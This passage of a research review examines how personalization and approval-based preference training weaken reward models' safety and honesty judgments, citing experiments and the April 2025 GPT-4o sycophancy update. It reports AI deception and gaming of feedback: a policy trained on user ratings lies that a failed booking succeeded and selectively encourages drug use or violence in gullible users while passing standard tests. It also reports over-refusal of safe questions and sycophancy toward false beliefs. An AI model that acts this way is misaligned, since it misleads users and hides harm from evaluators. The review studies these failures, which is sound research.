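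Puri and Prakash also measured the angle between the model's internal states for the sound answer and the harmful answer in each pair. At the last token, it fell from 27.6° to 4.0° in the Llama politeness copy and from 31.3° to 8.0° in the Qwen one. They call this compression. It was much weaker in the average over all the tokens of an answer, where the Llama angle fell only from about 29° to 24°. The states therefore still differ over most of the text, but much less of that difference reaches the last token, which is the only token the head uses.

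So the model may still encode which advice is harmful but no longer use that information in the score. That would be closer to the "spurious" forgetting described earlier than to erasure. The angles can't settle this, because differences in vocabulary or topic between the answers could also keep the average states apart. A better test would be to train a simple classifier to detect harmful advice from the internal states. *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning* (2026) ran a similar test on language models. After harmless fine-tuning, the models refused fewer harmful requests, but a linear classifier could still identify those requests from their internal states. The study covered requests rather than answers, and policies rather than reward models, so it only makes the same outcome plausible here.

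Compression could also make the damage slower to repair. Xie, Bai and colleagues (2025) show in *When Distance Distracts* that the Bradley–Terry update from a pair tends to grow with both the size of the error and the distance between the two answers' internal states. In the reward models they studied, the answers in reasoning pairs were much closer together than those in safety pairs, so reasoning pairs got weaker updates. The angles and lengths above imply that the typical distance between a sound and a harmful answer fell from about 70 to about 10 in the politeness copy. A safety pair added to later training might then have several times less influence than it had originally. This is uncertain, because the answers in other kinds of pairs have probably moved closer together too, and common optimizers partly compensate for small updates.

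### What harmful labels add

The copies trained on harmful labels were about as compressed as the politeness copies. In the Llama model, the angle between the two answers at the last token was 3.5° after harmful medical training and 4.0° after harmful financial training. In the Qwen model, the politeness copy was the most compressed.

The difference is a small further rotation. In the politeness copy, sound answers were still 1.2° closer to w than harmful ones. After training on harmful labels, the harmful answers were closer by 1.1° or 1.4°. Near 90°, each degree changes the reward in this model by about 2.5 points, so a swing of 2° to 3° turns a margin of 3 into one of about −3. In the original model, the harmful answers would have had to move 15° closer to w, relative to the sound ones, before the order changed.

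Nobody has tested whether a few bad labels would be enough to invert a politeness-tuned reward model. One way to test this is to train the original model and the politeness-tuned copy on the same harmful pairs and count how many it takes to invert each.

The inversion spread widely but not everywhere. The Llama copy trained on harmful medical advice preferred the harmful answer in all 100 pairs about home safety, but in only 55 of the 100 about relationships. On the open-ended questions, it chose the harmful answer 17% of the time, and the financial copy chose it 37% of the time. The Qwen copies were somewhat worse, at 24% and 51%. On the safety part of RewardBench 2, the four adapter-trained copies lost 7 to 12 points but still scored above 80%. Puri and Prakash infer that their training taught the models to prefer plausible bad advice rather than harm in general.

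They also argue that compression comes before inversion. After only 10 of the 63 updates, the two Llama copies trained on harmful advice still ranked more than 90% of the pairs correctly, although their average margins had fallen from 37 to between 8 and 9. This is weaker evidence than it may seem, because an average margin that falls gradually from 37 to −3 has to pass through 8 whatever the mechanism.

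The two kinds of answer stayed close together at the end, which is more informative. A reward model could invert by swapping their positions, with harmful answers at 78° and sound ones at 93°, but that didn't happen. Whether a reward model needs compression to invert is still open. Puri and Prakash suggest testing this by training on harmful labels with a penalty that stops the original margins from shrinking.

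### Language models trained on the same pairs

Puri and Prakash also trained the two language models that Skywork had built the reward models from, using the same 1,000 harmful pairs and two training methods. Supervised fine-tuning trains a model to reproduce the preferred answer and doesn't use the other. Direct preference optimization (DPO) uses both answers and a Bradley–Terry loss, but instead of a separate score, the loss uses the change in how likely the language model is to write each answer.

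A language model has no reward to compare, so Puri and Prakash counted how often it gave the harmful answer a higher average log-probability per token than the other answer.

| Starting model | Before training | Supervised fine-tuning | DPO | Reward model, same pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | 25% | 54–56% | 67–71% | 88–98% |
| Qwen | 23% | 46–47% | 30–31% | 92–96% |

The ranges cover the medical and financial training sets. The reward models changed far more than the language models, even though they started with no errors and the language models started with many. The language models changed even less in free writing. On the eight open-ended questions, between 1% and 8% of their answers were misaligned after supervised fine-tuning, and none of 800 answers were misaligned after DPO.

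Puri and Prakash conclude that reward models are more vulnerable to inversion than language models. Their results support this for one training recipe, but the two measurements aren't equivalent. A reward model is trained only to rank answers, whereas the probability a language model gives an answer also depends on how natural the phrasing is. This probably explains why even the untrained Llama model "preferred" a quarter of the harmful answers. A recipe that suits a reward model may also be too weak for DPO.

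The internal changes also differed. In the Llama language model, DPO increased the angle between sound and harmful answers at the last token from 19° to more than 50°, yet the model came to favor the harmful ones. A model's preferences can therefore reverse without compression. DPO may differ from reward-model training here because its implicit reward adds up contributions from every token of an answer, while a reward model's head uses only one position. Supervised fine-tuning compressed the Llama model's angle to 8° or 9° but hardly changed the Qwen model's. Results about forgetting in policies may not apply to reward models, even when both start from the same language model and train on the same data.

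### Was politeness the cause?

The politer answers in the control data were also 29% longer on average than the others and contained 37% more hedging words. Of the politer answers, 41% had an exclamation mark, compared with none of the others. They also tended to be vaguer. In the headache example, the polite answer left out the likely causes. The harmful training sets were much better balanced in length and hedging, so harm is not the only difference between the control and harmful copies.

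In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) show how misleading such differences can be. They fine-tuned a language model on risky financial advice until it gave misaligned answers, and then trained it on safe advice. About 40 safe examples seemed to correct the misalignment, and a second round of risky advice then had little effect. But the safe answers were considerably longer than the risky ones. When they matched the lengths, the second round made the model misaligned again.

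A learned preference for hedging is a plausible explanation for the politeness copies' errors. In the advice test, the harmful answers contain more hedging words than the sound ones (3.4 on average, against 2.6), so this preference would favor the harmful answers. In the open-ended test, the sound answers contain more hedging words (3.6 against 3.1), and the politeness copies made almost no errors. The correlation between a pair's difference in hedging and its margin also rose after training, from 0.07 to 0.26, which is still weak. Puri and Prakash suggest vagueness as another explanation, since their harmful answers are also more reassuring.

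If hedging or vagueness caused the errors, a preference for politeness alone might have been harmless. But the real users a model is personalized to also have preferences that mix several traits. Someone who likes warm answers will often choose longer, vaguer and more reassuring ones, and a reward model fitted to those choices will learn to favor all of these traits, including the reassurance that makes some bad medical advice appealing.

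A different part of the training setup might explain the shrinking scale. Besides the Bradley–Terry loss, Puri and Prakash used a "reward-centering" penalty, which goes back to Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*. Eisenstein and colleagues wanted to combine the scores of several reward models. Since adding a constant to all of a model's rewards for a prompt leaves its margins unchanged, the scores of different models aren't comparable. To fix this, they penalized the squared sum of the two rewards in each pair:

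η × (r(A) + r(B))².

Puri and Prakash set η to 0.01, the value Hugging Face recommends in *Reward Modeling*, its documentation for a software library that trains such models. The library leaves the penalty off by default.

The penalty may have dominated early training. Suppose the sound medical answers in the politeness data began with rewards near 30, like the sound answers in the test. The two rewards in a pair would then sum to about 60, making the penalty 0.01 × 60² = 36, while the Bradley–Terry loss is only 0.69 when the model is indifferent between the two answers. The penalty would push each reward down with a gradient of 0.02 × 60 = 1.2, while the Bradley–Terry loss would push the two rewards apart with a gradient of 0.5 each. The model would therefore have been learning mainly to give sound medical answers a reward of zero. Sound answers in the test did end up with an average reward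 of 0.1.

Subtracting 30 from every reward would satisfy the centering penalty without shrinking any margin. But the politeness data contain no harmful answers, so nothing in the training favored that solution over one that also moved the rewards for sound and harmful answers closer together. If this explanation is right, much of the compression in the politeness copies comes from an optional setting, and a developer who leaves the penalty off might see less of it. Puri and Prakash report no run without the penalty, though one would be easy to do. The penalty is less important for explaining the copies trained on harmful labels, where the Bradley–Terry loss itself starts near 37 and pushes strongly against the original margin.

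Almost every result also comes from a single training run. The random choice of test pairs makes the 9.5% error rate uncertain by about 2 percentage points either way, and the 40% rate for medical pairs after full fine-tuning uncertain by about 10. Variation between training runs would add to that, and it can be large. Eisenstein and colleagues trained 25 reward models for each task and model size, varying only the random seeds. The models were nearly equally accurate on familiar data but diverged on unfamiliar data. Safety pairs are unfamiliar to a reward model being tuned on politeness, so repeating the experiment could give a noticeably different error rate. The compression is better supported, because it appeared in all eight tuned copies, three of which were trained on politeness.

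Both original models share a developer and a training recipe, and they began with unusually clear-cut preferences on this test, with no errors in 799 pairs. A reward model from another developer might start with narrower margins, or might keep its margins better. The test also covers only one kind of harm, bad advice in response to an innocent question, so it doesn't measure whether politeness training affects how a reward model scores answers to openly dangerous requests.

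## When does later preference training erase earlier safety preferences?

The politeness pairs never labelled harmful advice as preferred, yet training on them weakened the reward models' preference for sound advice. Other preference data favor harm more directly, because a user who always picks the fuller answer will sometimes pick one that safety training had marked as worse. Safety preferences can therefore disappear through conflict, when new labels contradict the old ones, or through drift, when the new labels don't favor either harmful or safe answers but training on them changes weights that the safety preferences depend on.

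In the earlier calculation for a reward model's head, conflict means that d · s, which determines the change in the safety margin, is negative for most of the user's pairs. With drift, d · s can average out to zero at the start of training. Developers can find conflict before training by looking for harmful answers that the user preferred, but they would find nothing wrong with the politeness data this way.

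### Labels that pull in opposite directions

The standard example of conflict comes from *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022), in which crowdworkers compared pairs of answers in two separate tasks. For helpfulness, workers asked an assistant for help with writing, questions or decisions and picked the more helpful and honest answer. For harmlessness, they tried to provoke the assistant into bad behavior and picked the more harmful answer, which then counted as the worse one.

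Bai and colleagues trained reward models on mixtures of the helpfulness and harmlessness datasets, going from all helpfulness to all harmlessness in steps of 10%. Every mixture had 42,000 comparisons. Models trained on only one dataset did significantly worse than chance on comparisons from the other.

The helpfulness models scored below chance on the harmlessness pairs, which means they had learned to favor the harmful answer, presumably because the more helpful reply to someone planning a bank robbery is also the more harmful one. They hadn't forgotten any safety preferences, since they were never trained on harmlessness first. The result shows that training on helpfulness labels alone can push a reward model toward harmful answers.

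Mixing the data mostly solved the problem, especially in large models. Large models trained on only helpfulness or only harmlessness data had lower average accuracy on the two tests, but including a modest share of the other kind closed most of the gap. Average accuracy stayed fairly flat across the more balanced mixtures. In another experiment, Bai and colleagues raised the weight of the harmlessness loss from 1 to 10, which cut helpfulness accuracy by 7.4% in a model with 13 million parameters but by only 1.5% in one with 52 billion.

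They suggest that a large model may first classify a request as reasonable or harmful, then score the answers by the matching standard. If so, the two sets of labels are compatible for any model that can tell the requests apart. But the model needs both kinds of labels to learn the two standards, and one user's pairs may supply only one kind.

Conflict also seems to occur only between certain pairs of goals. When Bai and colleagues mixed comparisons of summaries with their helpfulness and harmlessness data, their large reward models did as well on each dataset as models trained on that dataset alone.

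Two later studies measured the conflict between helpfulness and harmlessness. Lou, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Sequential Preference Optimization*, trained one reward model on each. The helpfulness model correctly ranked 67.1% of new helpfulness pairs but only 37.1% of harmlessness pairs. The harmlessness model correctly ranked 71.0% of the harmlessness pairs and 35.4% of the helpfulness pairs.

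Tanwar and Atanasova (2026), in *Understanding Helpfulness and Harmless Tension in Reward Models*, trained 54 small reward models on HH-RLHF, the public version of Bai and colleagues' data. The harmlessness-only models learned to favor refusals even when a request was harmless. On XSTest, which contains dangerous requests and harmless ones that sound dangerous, these models favored a refusal in 99% of the pairs that called for one, but favored a helpful answer in only 6% of the pairs with harmless requests. Much of the conflict between helpfulness and harmlessness in HH-RLHF may therefore be about refusal rather than harm itself.

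The models that Tanwar and Atanasova trained on both kinds of data often did worse than the specialists trained on only one. They got right only 43% of the pairs that at least one specialist had ranked correctly on RewardBench's dangerous requests, compared with 87% on its offensive requests. Even when they still ranked a pair correctly, the rewards were closer to zero. Bai and colleagues had more helpfulness than harmlessness comparisons, which may explain part of the loss on safety. Small models also did worst with mixed data in their experiments.

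Tanwar and Atanasova also identified the neurons most active on helpfulness data and on harmlessness data, and nearly half were the same for both. When they copied the activity of these shared neurons into a mixed model, its scores moved in opposite directions depending on whether the activity came from a helpfulness specialist or a harmlessness specialist. This is roughly what one would expect if a small network has to use the same parts for two incompatible jobs.

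### Training on one goal after another

Personalization normally comes after safety training, so the order of training matters as well as the labels. Bhandari, Fay and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Beyond Uniform Forgetting* by training a policy, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, with DPO and LoRA adapters.

DPO's implicit reward for an answer y is β log(π(y) / π₀(y)). Here π(y) is the probability that the policy writes y, π₀(y) is the probability that a fixed reference model writes y, and β is a constant. The reward is positive if training has made the answer more likely. A pair's margin is again the difference between its two rewards.

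Bhandari and colleagues took two goals from each of four preference datasets and trained on them in both orders. After each stage, they tested the policy on new pairs for both goals, always using the original Llama model as the reference. "Accuracy" is the share of pairs with a positive margin, meaning that training has increased the preferred answer's lead compared with the original model. The original model scores 50% by definition. A policy that scores 61% may still favor the safe answer in nearly all pairs, as the original model may have done before training.

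The third column of the table shows accuracy on the earlier goal before and after the later training. The last column shows how training the original model on the later goal alone affects the earlier one.

| Dataset | Order of training | Accuracy on the earlier goal | Accuracy on that goal after training only on the later one |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | Harmlessness, then helpfulness | 67.0% → 61.4% | 41.1% |
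| HH-RLHF | Helpfulness, then harmlessness | 66.1% → 55.4% | 38.1% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | Harmlessness, then helpfulness | 95.6% → 95.9% | 73.5% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | Helpfulness, then harmlessness | 67.3% → 57.4% | 51.4% |
| HelpSteer2 | Verbosity, then coherence | 86.1% → 80.1% | 45.3% |
| HelpSteer2 | Coherence, then verbosity | 66.0% → 57.0% | 51.2% |
| UltraFeedback | Instruction-following, then honesty | 85.1% → 87.8% | 85.8% |
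| UltraFeedback | Honesty, then instruction-following | 82.4% → 84.1% | 84.3% |

In HH-RLHF, later helpfulness training undid about a third of the gain in harmlessness accuracy and shrank the average harmlessness margin by 24%. In PKU-SafeRLHF, harmlessness accuracy held steady and the margin grew from 14.1 to 16.9. In UltraFeedback, honesty improved under instruction-following training. The 1.7-point rise in honesty accuracy is within sampling error, but the policy's average preference per token also moved towards the honest answer in 78% of pairs.

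Bhandari and colleagues infer that whether later training erases earlier preferences depends on signal strength and compatibility. They use "signal strength" to mean the size of the margin a goal produces in training. Harmlessness training produced an average margin of 0.9 on HH-RLHF and 14.1 on PKU-SafeRLHF, where many pairs contrast a refusal with a plainly unsafe answer. Compatible goals reward much the same answers, as instruction-following and honesty do in UltraFeedback.

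The last column suggests that whether the earlier goal survives depends more on its compatibility with the later goal than on signal strength. In PKU-SafeRLHF, training on helpfulness alone raised harmlessness accuracy to 73.5%. The preferred answers in those pairs were mostly benign, so helpfulness training also favoured safety, and it isn't surprising that safety survived it. In HH-RLHF, training on helpfulness alone lowered harmlessness accuracy to 41.1%, the same conflict Bai and colleagues found in reward models. Across all eight runs, the earlier goal held up only when training on the later goal alone would have raised accuracy on the earlier one well above 50%.

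Signal strength looks more important in the two runs where the last column is near 50%. Training on verbosity alone barely affected coherence, and training on PKU-SafeRLHF's harmlessness pairs alone barely affected helpfulness. But coherence fell 9 points when verbosity training came after it, and helpfulness fell 10 points when harmlessness training came after it. In both runs the later goal had a much stronger signal. The average margin was 4.0 for verbosity and 0.9 for coherence, and 14.1 for harmlessness and 0.6 for helpfulness. A new preference with a strong signal can apparently weaken an earlier one with a weak signal, even when the two don't conflict.

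All eight runs used one model and one random seed, so the pattern might not hold with more data. Average margins can also rise while accuracy falls. When later harmlessness training cut PKU-SafeRLHF's helpfulness accuracy from 67.3% to 57.4%, the average helpfulness margin doubled, which can happen if a few pairs gain a lot while many lose a little.

### Does safety survive better than helpfulness?

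In both of Bhandari and colleagues' safety datasets, later helpfulness training reduced harmlessness less than later harmlessness training reduced helpfulness. Plaut (2026), in *Safety Training May Persist Through Helpfulness Optimization in LLM Agents*, found a much larger gap in the same direction. He used DPO to train four language models to act as agents with simulated tools. In his study, safety means acting carefully on legitimate requests, such as checking which dose a doctor intended before changing a patient's record.

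Plaut measured how much of the difference between a safety-trained model and a helpfulness-trained model remained after a second round of training on the other goal. When safety training came first, 84% of the safety difference survived, compared with only 4% to 11% of the helpfulness difference, depending on β, when helpfulness training came first.

Plaut had expected helpfulness training to damage safety badly, and his result counts against the idea that later training always overrides earlier training. But he can't rule out that his helpfulness training was ineffective. The models also behaved unsafely before his safety training, so the experiment tests how well newly taught caution persists, rather than how well the safety preferences instilled by the models' developers do. Like Bhandari and colleagues, he tested policies rather than scalar reward models.

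Lou and colleagues provide earlier evidence that sequential training can severely damage what a model learned first, though in their main experiment that was helpfulness rather than safety. They trained policies with DPO on helpfulness and then on harmlessness, using data they had altered to include harmless but unhelpful refusals. Without a constraint to protect helpfulness, a seven-billion-parameter model ended up over-refusing, turning down between 31% and 63% of 200 safe questions, depending on how long the second stage lasted.

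They also ran a more artificial test in which the preferences didn't conflict. They trained a policy in four rounds, each rewarding a different special marker in the answer. Markers from the other rounds appeared at random in a tenth of both the preferred and the rejected answers, so later rounds gave no reason to drop them. After the fourth round, the policy used the latest marker in 99.7% of its answers, and the three earlier ones in 10.7%, 1.3% and 0%. An arbitrary habit learned in one short round is probably much easier to lose than a safety preference that developers trained at length, but the result shows that an earlier preference can fade even when later labels don't penalize it.

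### How safety can drift without opposition

Bhandari and colleagues looked for direct opposition by comparing gradients, the directions in which a loss changes fastest as the weights change. If g₁ is the gradient of the old goal's loss and g₂ is the gradient of the new one's, a small training step of size η on the new goal changes the old loss by about

−η g₁ · g₂ = −η |g₁| |g₂| cos θ,

where θ is the angle between them. If the goals were directly opposed, the cosine would be clearly negative and every step would raise the old loss. In all eight runs the average cosine was between −0.007 and 0.028, which corresponds to angles between 88° and 90.4°. To a first approximation, steps towards the new goal neither helped nor hurt the old one.

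Similarly, the adapter's overall weight change in the second stage was at right angles to its change in the first, so the weights didn't move back toward where they started. The distance they moved doesn't explain the losses either. They moved farthest on UltraFeedback, where both goals improved, and least on HelpSteer2, where both declined.

This is good evidence that the gradients don't directly oppose each other, but weaker evidence that the goals don't conflict. Gradients from small batches are noisy, and noise pulls a measured cosine towards zero. Slight opposition can also add up over a few hundred steps. The HH-RLHF runs had cosines of −0.004 and −0.007, which look neutral, yet training on either of that dataset's goals alone made the policy worse on the other. Bhandari and colleagues call their evidence suggestive, partly because they measured only the adapter's weights.

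Springer, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse*, offer a theory of how an update that starts at right angles to safety can still damage it. They assume that safe behavior is very sensitive to a few directions in the space of weights and insensitive to the rest, and that the new task's gradient initially has almost no component along the sensitive directions. The gradient changes as the weights move, however, because the loss surface is curved. Suppose the curvature gives the gradient a component along the sensitive directions that grows at a rate γ. After training for a time t:

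- the gradient's component along those directions is about γt;
- the weights have moved about γt²/2 along them;
- the safety loss, which is roughly ½λ times the square of that movement, is about λγ²t⁴/8, where λ measures how sensitive safety is.

Doubling the length of training would then multiply the damage by 16. A short run could look harmless while a somewhat longer one could cause a sudden failure, so a developer who tests safety after a few dozen pairs might learn little about the effect of several hundred.

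Springer and colleagues prove a lower bound of this form for early training, provided the curvature couples the new task to safety. Whether it does for a particular user's preferences has to be tested. Their experiments confirm that the sensitivity is concentrated in a few directions, but they don't measure the fourth-power growth. They also tried to predict harm from the overlap between a model's weight changes and the sensitive directions. This worked reasonably well when they updated all the weights, but not with LoRA.

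*When Safety Routing Breaks* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives more direct evidence that conflict isn't necessary. Guo and colleagues fine-tuned policies on harmless examples whose gradients conflicted most with safety, on those that conflicted least, and on random ones, and all three weakened refusals to a similar degree. In the worst case, 100 harmless examples raised the success rate of harmful requests from nearly 0% to 85.7%. Some earlier researchers had instead blamed safety losses on a minority of harmless-looking examples whose gradients oppose safety.

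The models still computed a signal favoring refusal. It kept growing through the later layers, but the signal favoring compliance rose earlier and ended up stronger. This fits the earlier evidence that harmless fine-tuning can make a model stop refusing requests it still recognizes as harmful.

It is unclear how far this carries over to reward models, which could drift either less or more than these policies did. They might drift less because Guo and colleagues used ordinary instruction data, in which every example shows the policy complying. That arguably pushes against refusal whatever the gradients look like, whereas a preference pair pushes a reward model that way only if the preferred answer complies more than the other one. They might drift more because DPO compares the policy with a reference model at every step, which limits how far it strays, and the ordinary Bradley–Terry loss for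 a reward model has no such limit.

### What to expect from typical user preferences

On this evidence, the most dangerous preference is a common one, a dislike of refusals. In *Let Them Down Easy!* (2025), Zheng, Hu and colleagues had 480 people put ambiguous requests to chatbots, such as asking for classic jokes, and rate the answers. Each request came with an assigned motive, either innocent or malicious. Participants preferred full compliance whatever the motive was. Given a refusal and a harmful answer, a user who dislikes refusals will often choose the harmful answer, which is the opposite of the label used in safety training. If the later training contains only such pairs, the results from Bai and colleagues suggest that the reward model will score harmful answers above safe ones, rather than merely stop favouring the safe ones.

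The answers users choose between matter a great deal. Zheng and colleagues also tested partial compliance, which gives general information but no actionable detail, and found that it cut negative reactions by more than half compared with a flat refusal. If users choose between a curt refusal and a safe, partial answer, they can express their dislike of refusals without rewarding a harmful answer.

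Appetite for risk is harder to judge because the line between it and bad advice is blurred. Wanting more shares and fewer bonds isn't unsafe, but Springer and colleagues found that fine-tuning a three-billion-parameter Llama policy on risky financial advice made it respond more harmfully to openly harmful requests. Its harmfulness score rose from 1.1 to 3.8 on a scale from 1 to 5, compared with at most 1.8 after training on random everyday instructions, school mathematics or dialogue summaries. In a small Qwen model the difference nearly vanished, since school mathematics alone raised the score from 1.2 to 3.4. For a reward model, the worry is that a bold investor will choose some plainly reckless answers, which would act as conflicting labels.

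Preferences about length don't concern harm, so any loss should come mainly from drift. They may still do more damage than this suggests, because length is easy to learn. In HelpSteer2, about 2,200 pairs were enough to give verbosity a margin four times as large as coherence's, and later training on verbosity lowered coherence by 9 points. None of these studies tested verbosity against safety. A preference for long answers could also conflict with safety directly, since refusals tend to be short, while a preference for short answers might make a reward model score refusals slightly too high.

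Training on tone preferences should also affect safety preferences mainly through drift, as it seems to have done in the politeness control. It would probably narrow the safety margin and cause some wrong rankings rather than invert them all, and training for a warm or empathetic tone may even help on some kinds of harmful requests.

None of these experiments includes political preferences, which could be neutral toward safety preferences or conflict with them. For example, if someone prefers answers that reflect their values on taxation, their labels are neutral about dangerous requests. But labels from someone who prefers answers that repeat their side's false claims conflict with honesty, and a reward model trained on them learns a form of sycophancy.

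## Does training on user approval weaken judgments of honesty?

Personalization threatens honesty differently from harmlessness because the person labeling the answers is often the person an honest answer would correct. Suppose a user writes that antibiotics will cure their flu and asks how long to take them. One answer agrees and suggests a week, while the other explains that antibiotics don't work on viruses. If the user picks the first, they reward a falsehood without knowing it. Someone who prefers instructions for a crime to a refusal can see what they are choosing, and so can a developer who reads the pair, but a false answer may look just like a true one to anyone who hasn't checked the facts.

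A large pool of annotators gives some protection against this. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked out when preference labels produce a reward model that favors agreement with a false belief. For a prompt that contains such a belief, pair each agreeing answer with each correcting one, and let P be the probability that an annotator prefers the agreeing answer. If people's choices fit the Bradley–Terry model and there is plenty of data, the agreeing answers get the higher average reward exactly when the average of

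log(P / (1 − P))

over these pairs is above zero.

Suppose 30% of annotators share the flu sufferer's mistake and pick the agreeing answer, while the rest pick the correction. Then P is 0.3, and the correcting answer scores 0.85 higher. If developers then tune the model on this user alone, who picks the agreeing answer nine times out of ten, P rises to 0.9 and the agreeing answer scores 2.2 higher. The preference reverses because the personalized model no longer counts the other annotators, most of whom picked the correction.

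Shapira and colleagues conjecture that the bias is strongest when the person who wrote the prompt also labels the answers. They didn't test this, but in most personalized preference data the same person does both.

Shapira and colleagues tested how general reward models score answers that agree with a user's false beliefs. They took factual questions, added either a user's wrong guess or an unjustified challenge to a first answer, and generated 64 agreeing and 64 correcting answers for each prompt. Public reward models gave the agreeing answers a higher average reward on roughly 30% to 40% of prompts. When the researchers used a reward model to choose the best of many answers, the chosen answers became more sycophantic on those prompts and less sycophantic on the rest. A general reward model may therefore have a fairly weak preference for honesty before anyone personalizes it.

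### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

The best-known case of approval training going wrong is an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, used by millions of people. OpenAI rolled out the update on April 24 and 25, 2025, and it made the model noticeably more sycophantic. The model flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI changed the system prompt that Sunday night and began restoring the earlier version on Monday.

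*Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives OpenAI's account of what caused the sycophancy. The company's reinforcement learning combines several reward signals, for things like correctness, safety and whether users like the answers. The update added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users, and it also included changes to memory and fresher data. OpenAI believes that together these changes weakened the influence of its primary reward signal, and that this signal had been keeping the model from flattering users too much. It calls this an early assessment and doesn't report an experiment that isolates the effect of the ratings.

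If OpenAI is right, the cause was dilution rather than forgetting. Dilution happens when a reward that favors honesty stays the same but counts for less in the total. Suppose the primary reward puts an honest answer 2 points ahead of a flattering one, while the approval reward puts the flattering answer 3 points ahead. If the primary reward has 90% of the weight, the honest answer's margin is

0.9 × 2 − 0.1 × 3 = 1.5.

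With equal weights, it is

0.5 × 2 − 0.5 × 3 = −0.5.

The total now favors flattery, although neither reward has changed its judgment of either answer.

Dilution and forgetting both make the policy more flattering, and its behavior alone doesn't show which has occurred because it learns only from the total reward. In forgetting, the primary reward no longer favors honesty, while in dilution a competing reward outweighs that preference. A developer can tell the two apart by scoring the same honest and flattering answers with each reward separately. Changing the weights fixes the total reward if the problem is dilution, but a reward model that has forgotten must be retrained or replaced. In both cases the policy still has to be retrained or rolled back.

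Adding a personal reward to a general one can dilute the general one. Cai and colleagues, for example, suggested combining a personalized reward with a shared safety model. That would protect honesty only if the shared model covers honesty and is weighted heavily enough to outweigh the personal reward when the two conflict.

OpenAI's tests before launch also show why user approval is a poor way to check a model trained on user approval. The company gave a small share of users the new model in A/B tests and judged the results partly by thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. A model trained to earn those ratings should do well on such a test whether it earns them by being useful or by flattering people. The offline evaluations generally looked good too, but none of those required for launch specifically tracked sycophancy. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI launched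 it because users seemed to like it. The company later called this the wrong decision.

### Do people reward agreement?

Preference data are more mixed than the GPT-4o case suggests on whether people generally prefer flattery. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) examined three datasets of human choices. They used a language model to judge whether each user's claim was valid and how far each answer agreed with it. The model matched the majority of human labels on 92% of 299 test items.

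The main measure is how often the preferred answer was the more agreeable one, minus how often it was the less agreeable one. Ties were the most common outcome in all three datasets. The table gives the difference in percentage points, for all claims and for three kinds of claim.

| Claims | HH-RLHF | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | +10.6 | +8.6 | +1.5 |
| Valid factual claims | +14.5 | +14.2 | +4.1 |
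| Contested moral or interpersonal claims | +14.7 | +19.6 | +3.3 |
| Invalid moral or interpersonal claims | +3.4 | +23.4 | −2.3 |

Much of the preference for agreement comes from cases where the user was right, so choosing the agreeable answer wasn't a mistake. The troubling figure is the 23.4-point preference for agreement with invalid moral claims in Chatbot Arena. By contrast, Community Alignment's annotators slightly preferred the less agreeable answer to such claims.

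Bhattacharjee and colleagues suggest that the difference may come from how each dataset was collected. Chatbot Arena's voters are real users who may pick the answer they personally like, whereas Community Alignment recruited people in five countries for a study of diverse values. This fits the conjecture that people are more biased when they judge answers to their own prompts. HH-RLHF fits it less well. Its crowdworkers also held the conversations they judged, but the gap for invalid moral claims was only 3.4 points. Perhaps a paid worker acting as a user has less at stake than someone asking about their own quarrel.

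Personalized training data would probably resemble Chatbot Arena more than Community Alignment, since real users would be rating answers to their own questions. An average gap near zero could mean that nobody cares about agreement, or that some people strongly want it while others strongly want correction. Personalization would fit each person separately. In the preference data, choices favored agreement more in conversations where the user seemed less open to disagreement. A reward model fitted to someone who is rarely open to disagreement could therefore learn a stronger bias towards agreement than the pooled average.

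Labels can weaken a reward model's judgments of honesty even when each label is reasonable. If a user is usually right and usually picks the answer that agrees with them, the model could learn to reward agreement itself, even when the user is wrong. This would be a form of drift, because no label favors a false answer. Bhattacharjee and colleagues raise this possibility but didn't train a reward model on the data to test it.

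An experiment with live assistants suggests that users penalize correction more than they reward extra flattery. In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, Naveed and Fain (2026) tested four versions of GPT-5.4-mini: one told to put accuracy ahead of agreement, two told to be sycophantic to different degrees, and one given no special instructions. When a simulated user repeatedly pushed for a wrong answer on TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions, the accuracy-first version was right 81.9% of the time, compared with 59.6% for the version without special instructions and 8.7% for the most sycophantic one.

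About 200 people then discussed policy questions with one of these assistants, and a similar number used one for feedback on their emails. They rated the accurate version as less respectful and less satisfying than the other three. But Naveed and Fain found no significant difference between the ordinary version and the sycophantic ones.

A reward trained on these ratings would therefore favor the ordinary assistant over the more accurate one, without clearly favoring extreme sycophancy. The result for sycophancy is less certain because only about 50 people used each version in each study, so the studies could have missed a modest preference for flattery. The tasks also rarely required correcting a participant's factual error.

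### When training does reward approval

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, tested what happens when user approval is the main training signal. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which had already had safety training. Other language models simulated users and rated its answers. The researchers then trained the model directly on these individual thumbs-up or thumbs-down ratings, without a separate reward model, and repeated the cycle.

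In one setting, the policy tried to book something for the user, but the booking tool returned an error that the user couldn't see. Users tended to give a bad rating when the policy mentioned the error, so the policy learned to say that the booking had succeeded, or to talk the user out of the trip. This can happen even if users dislike being lied to, as long as they are pleased by good news that they can't check.

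The policy could also learn to mislead some users and not others. In simulated therapy conversations, Williams and colleagues made as few as 2% of users gullible or overdependent, and only those users gave good ratings when the policy encouraged harmful behavior. The policy learned to identify these users from their background descriptions and encouraged their drug use or violence, while still giving the other 98% appropriate advice. Its scores on standard tests of sycophancy and toxicity didn't change.

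The policy still gave safe answers to most people but had learned when not to give them, so this isn't forgetting in the ordinary sense. A reward model that takes a user label or profile as input could learn the same kind of exception, and a safety test without that input would miss it. Williams and colleagues expect the effects to be worse if each user has their own adapter, but they didn't test this.

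Attempts to prevent the problem had mixed results. In the therapy setting, replacing up to three quarters of the training data with ordinary safety data barely reduced the harmful behavior, even though it improved scores on the standard tests. Another attempt used a second language model to remove harmful conversations from the training data. In the booking setting, this stopped the outright lies, but the trained model instead discouraged users from booking, which is harder to detect.

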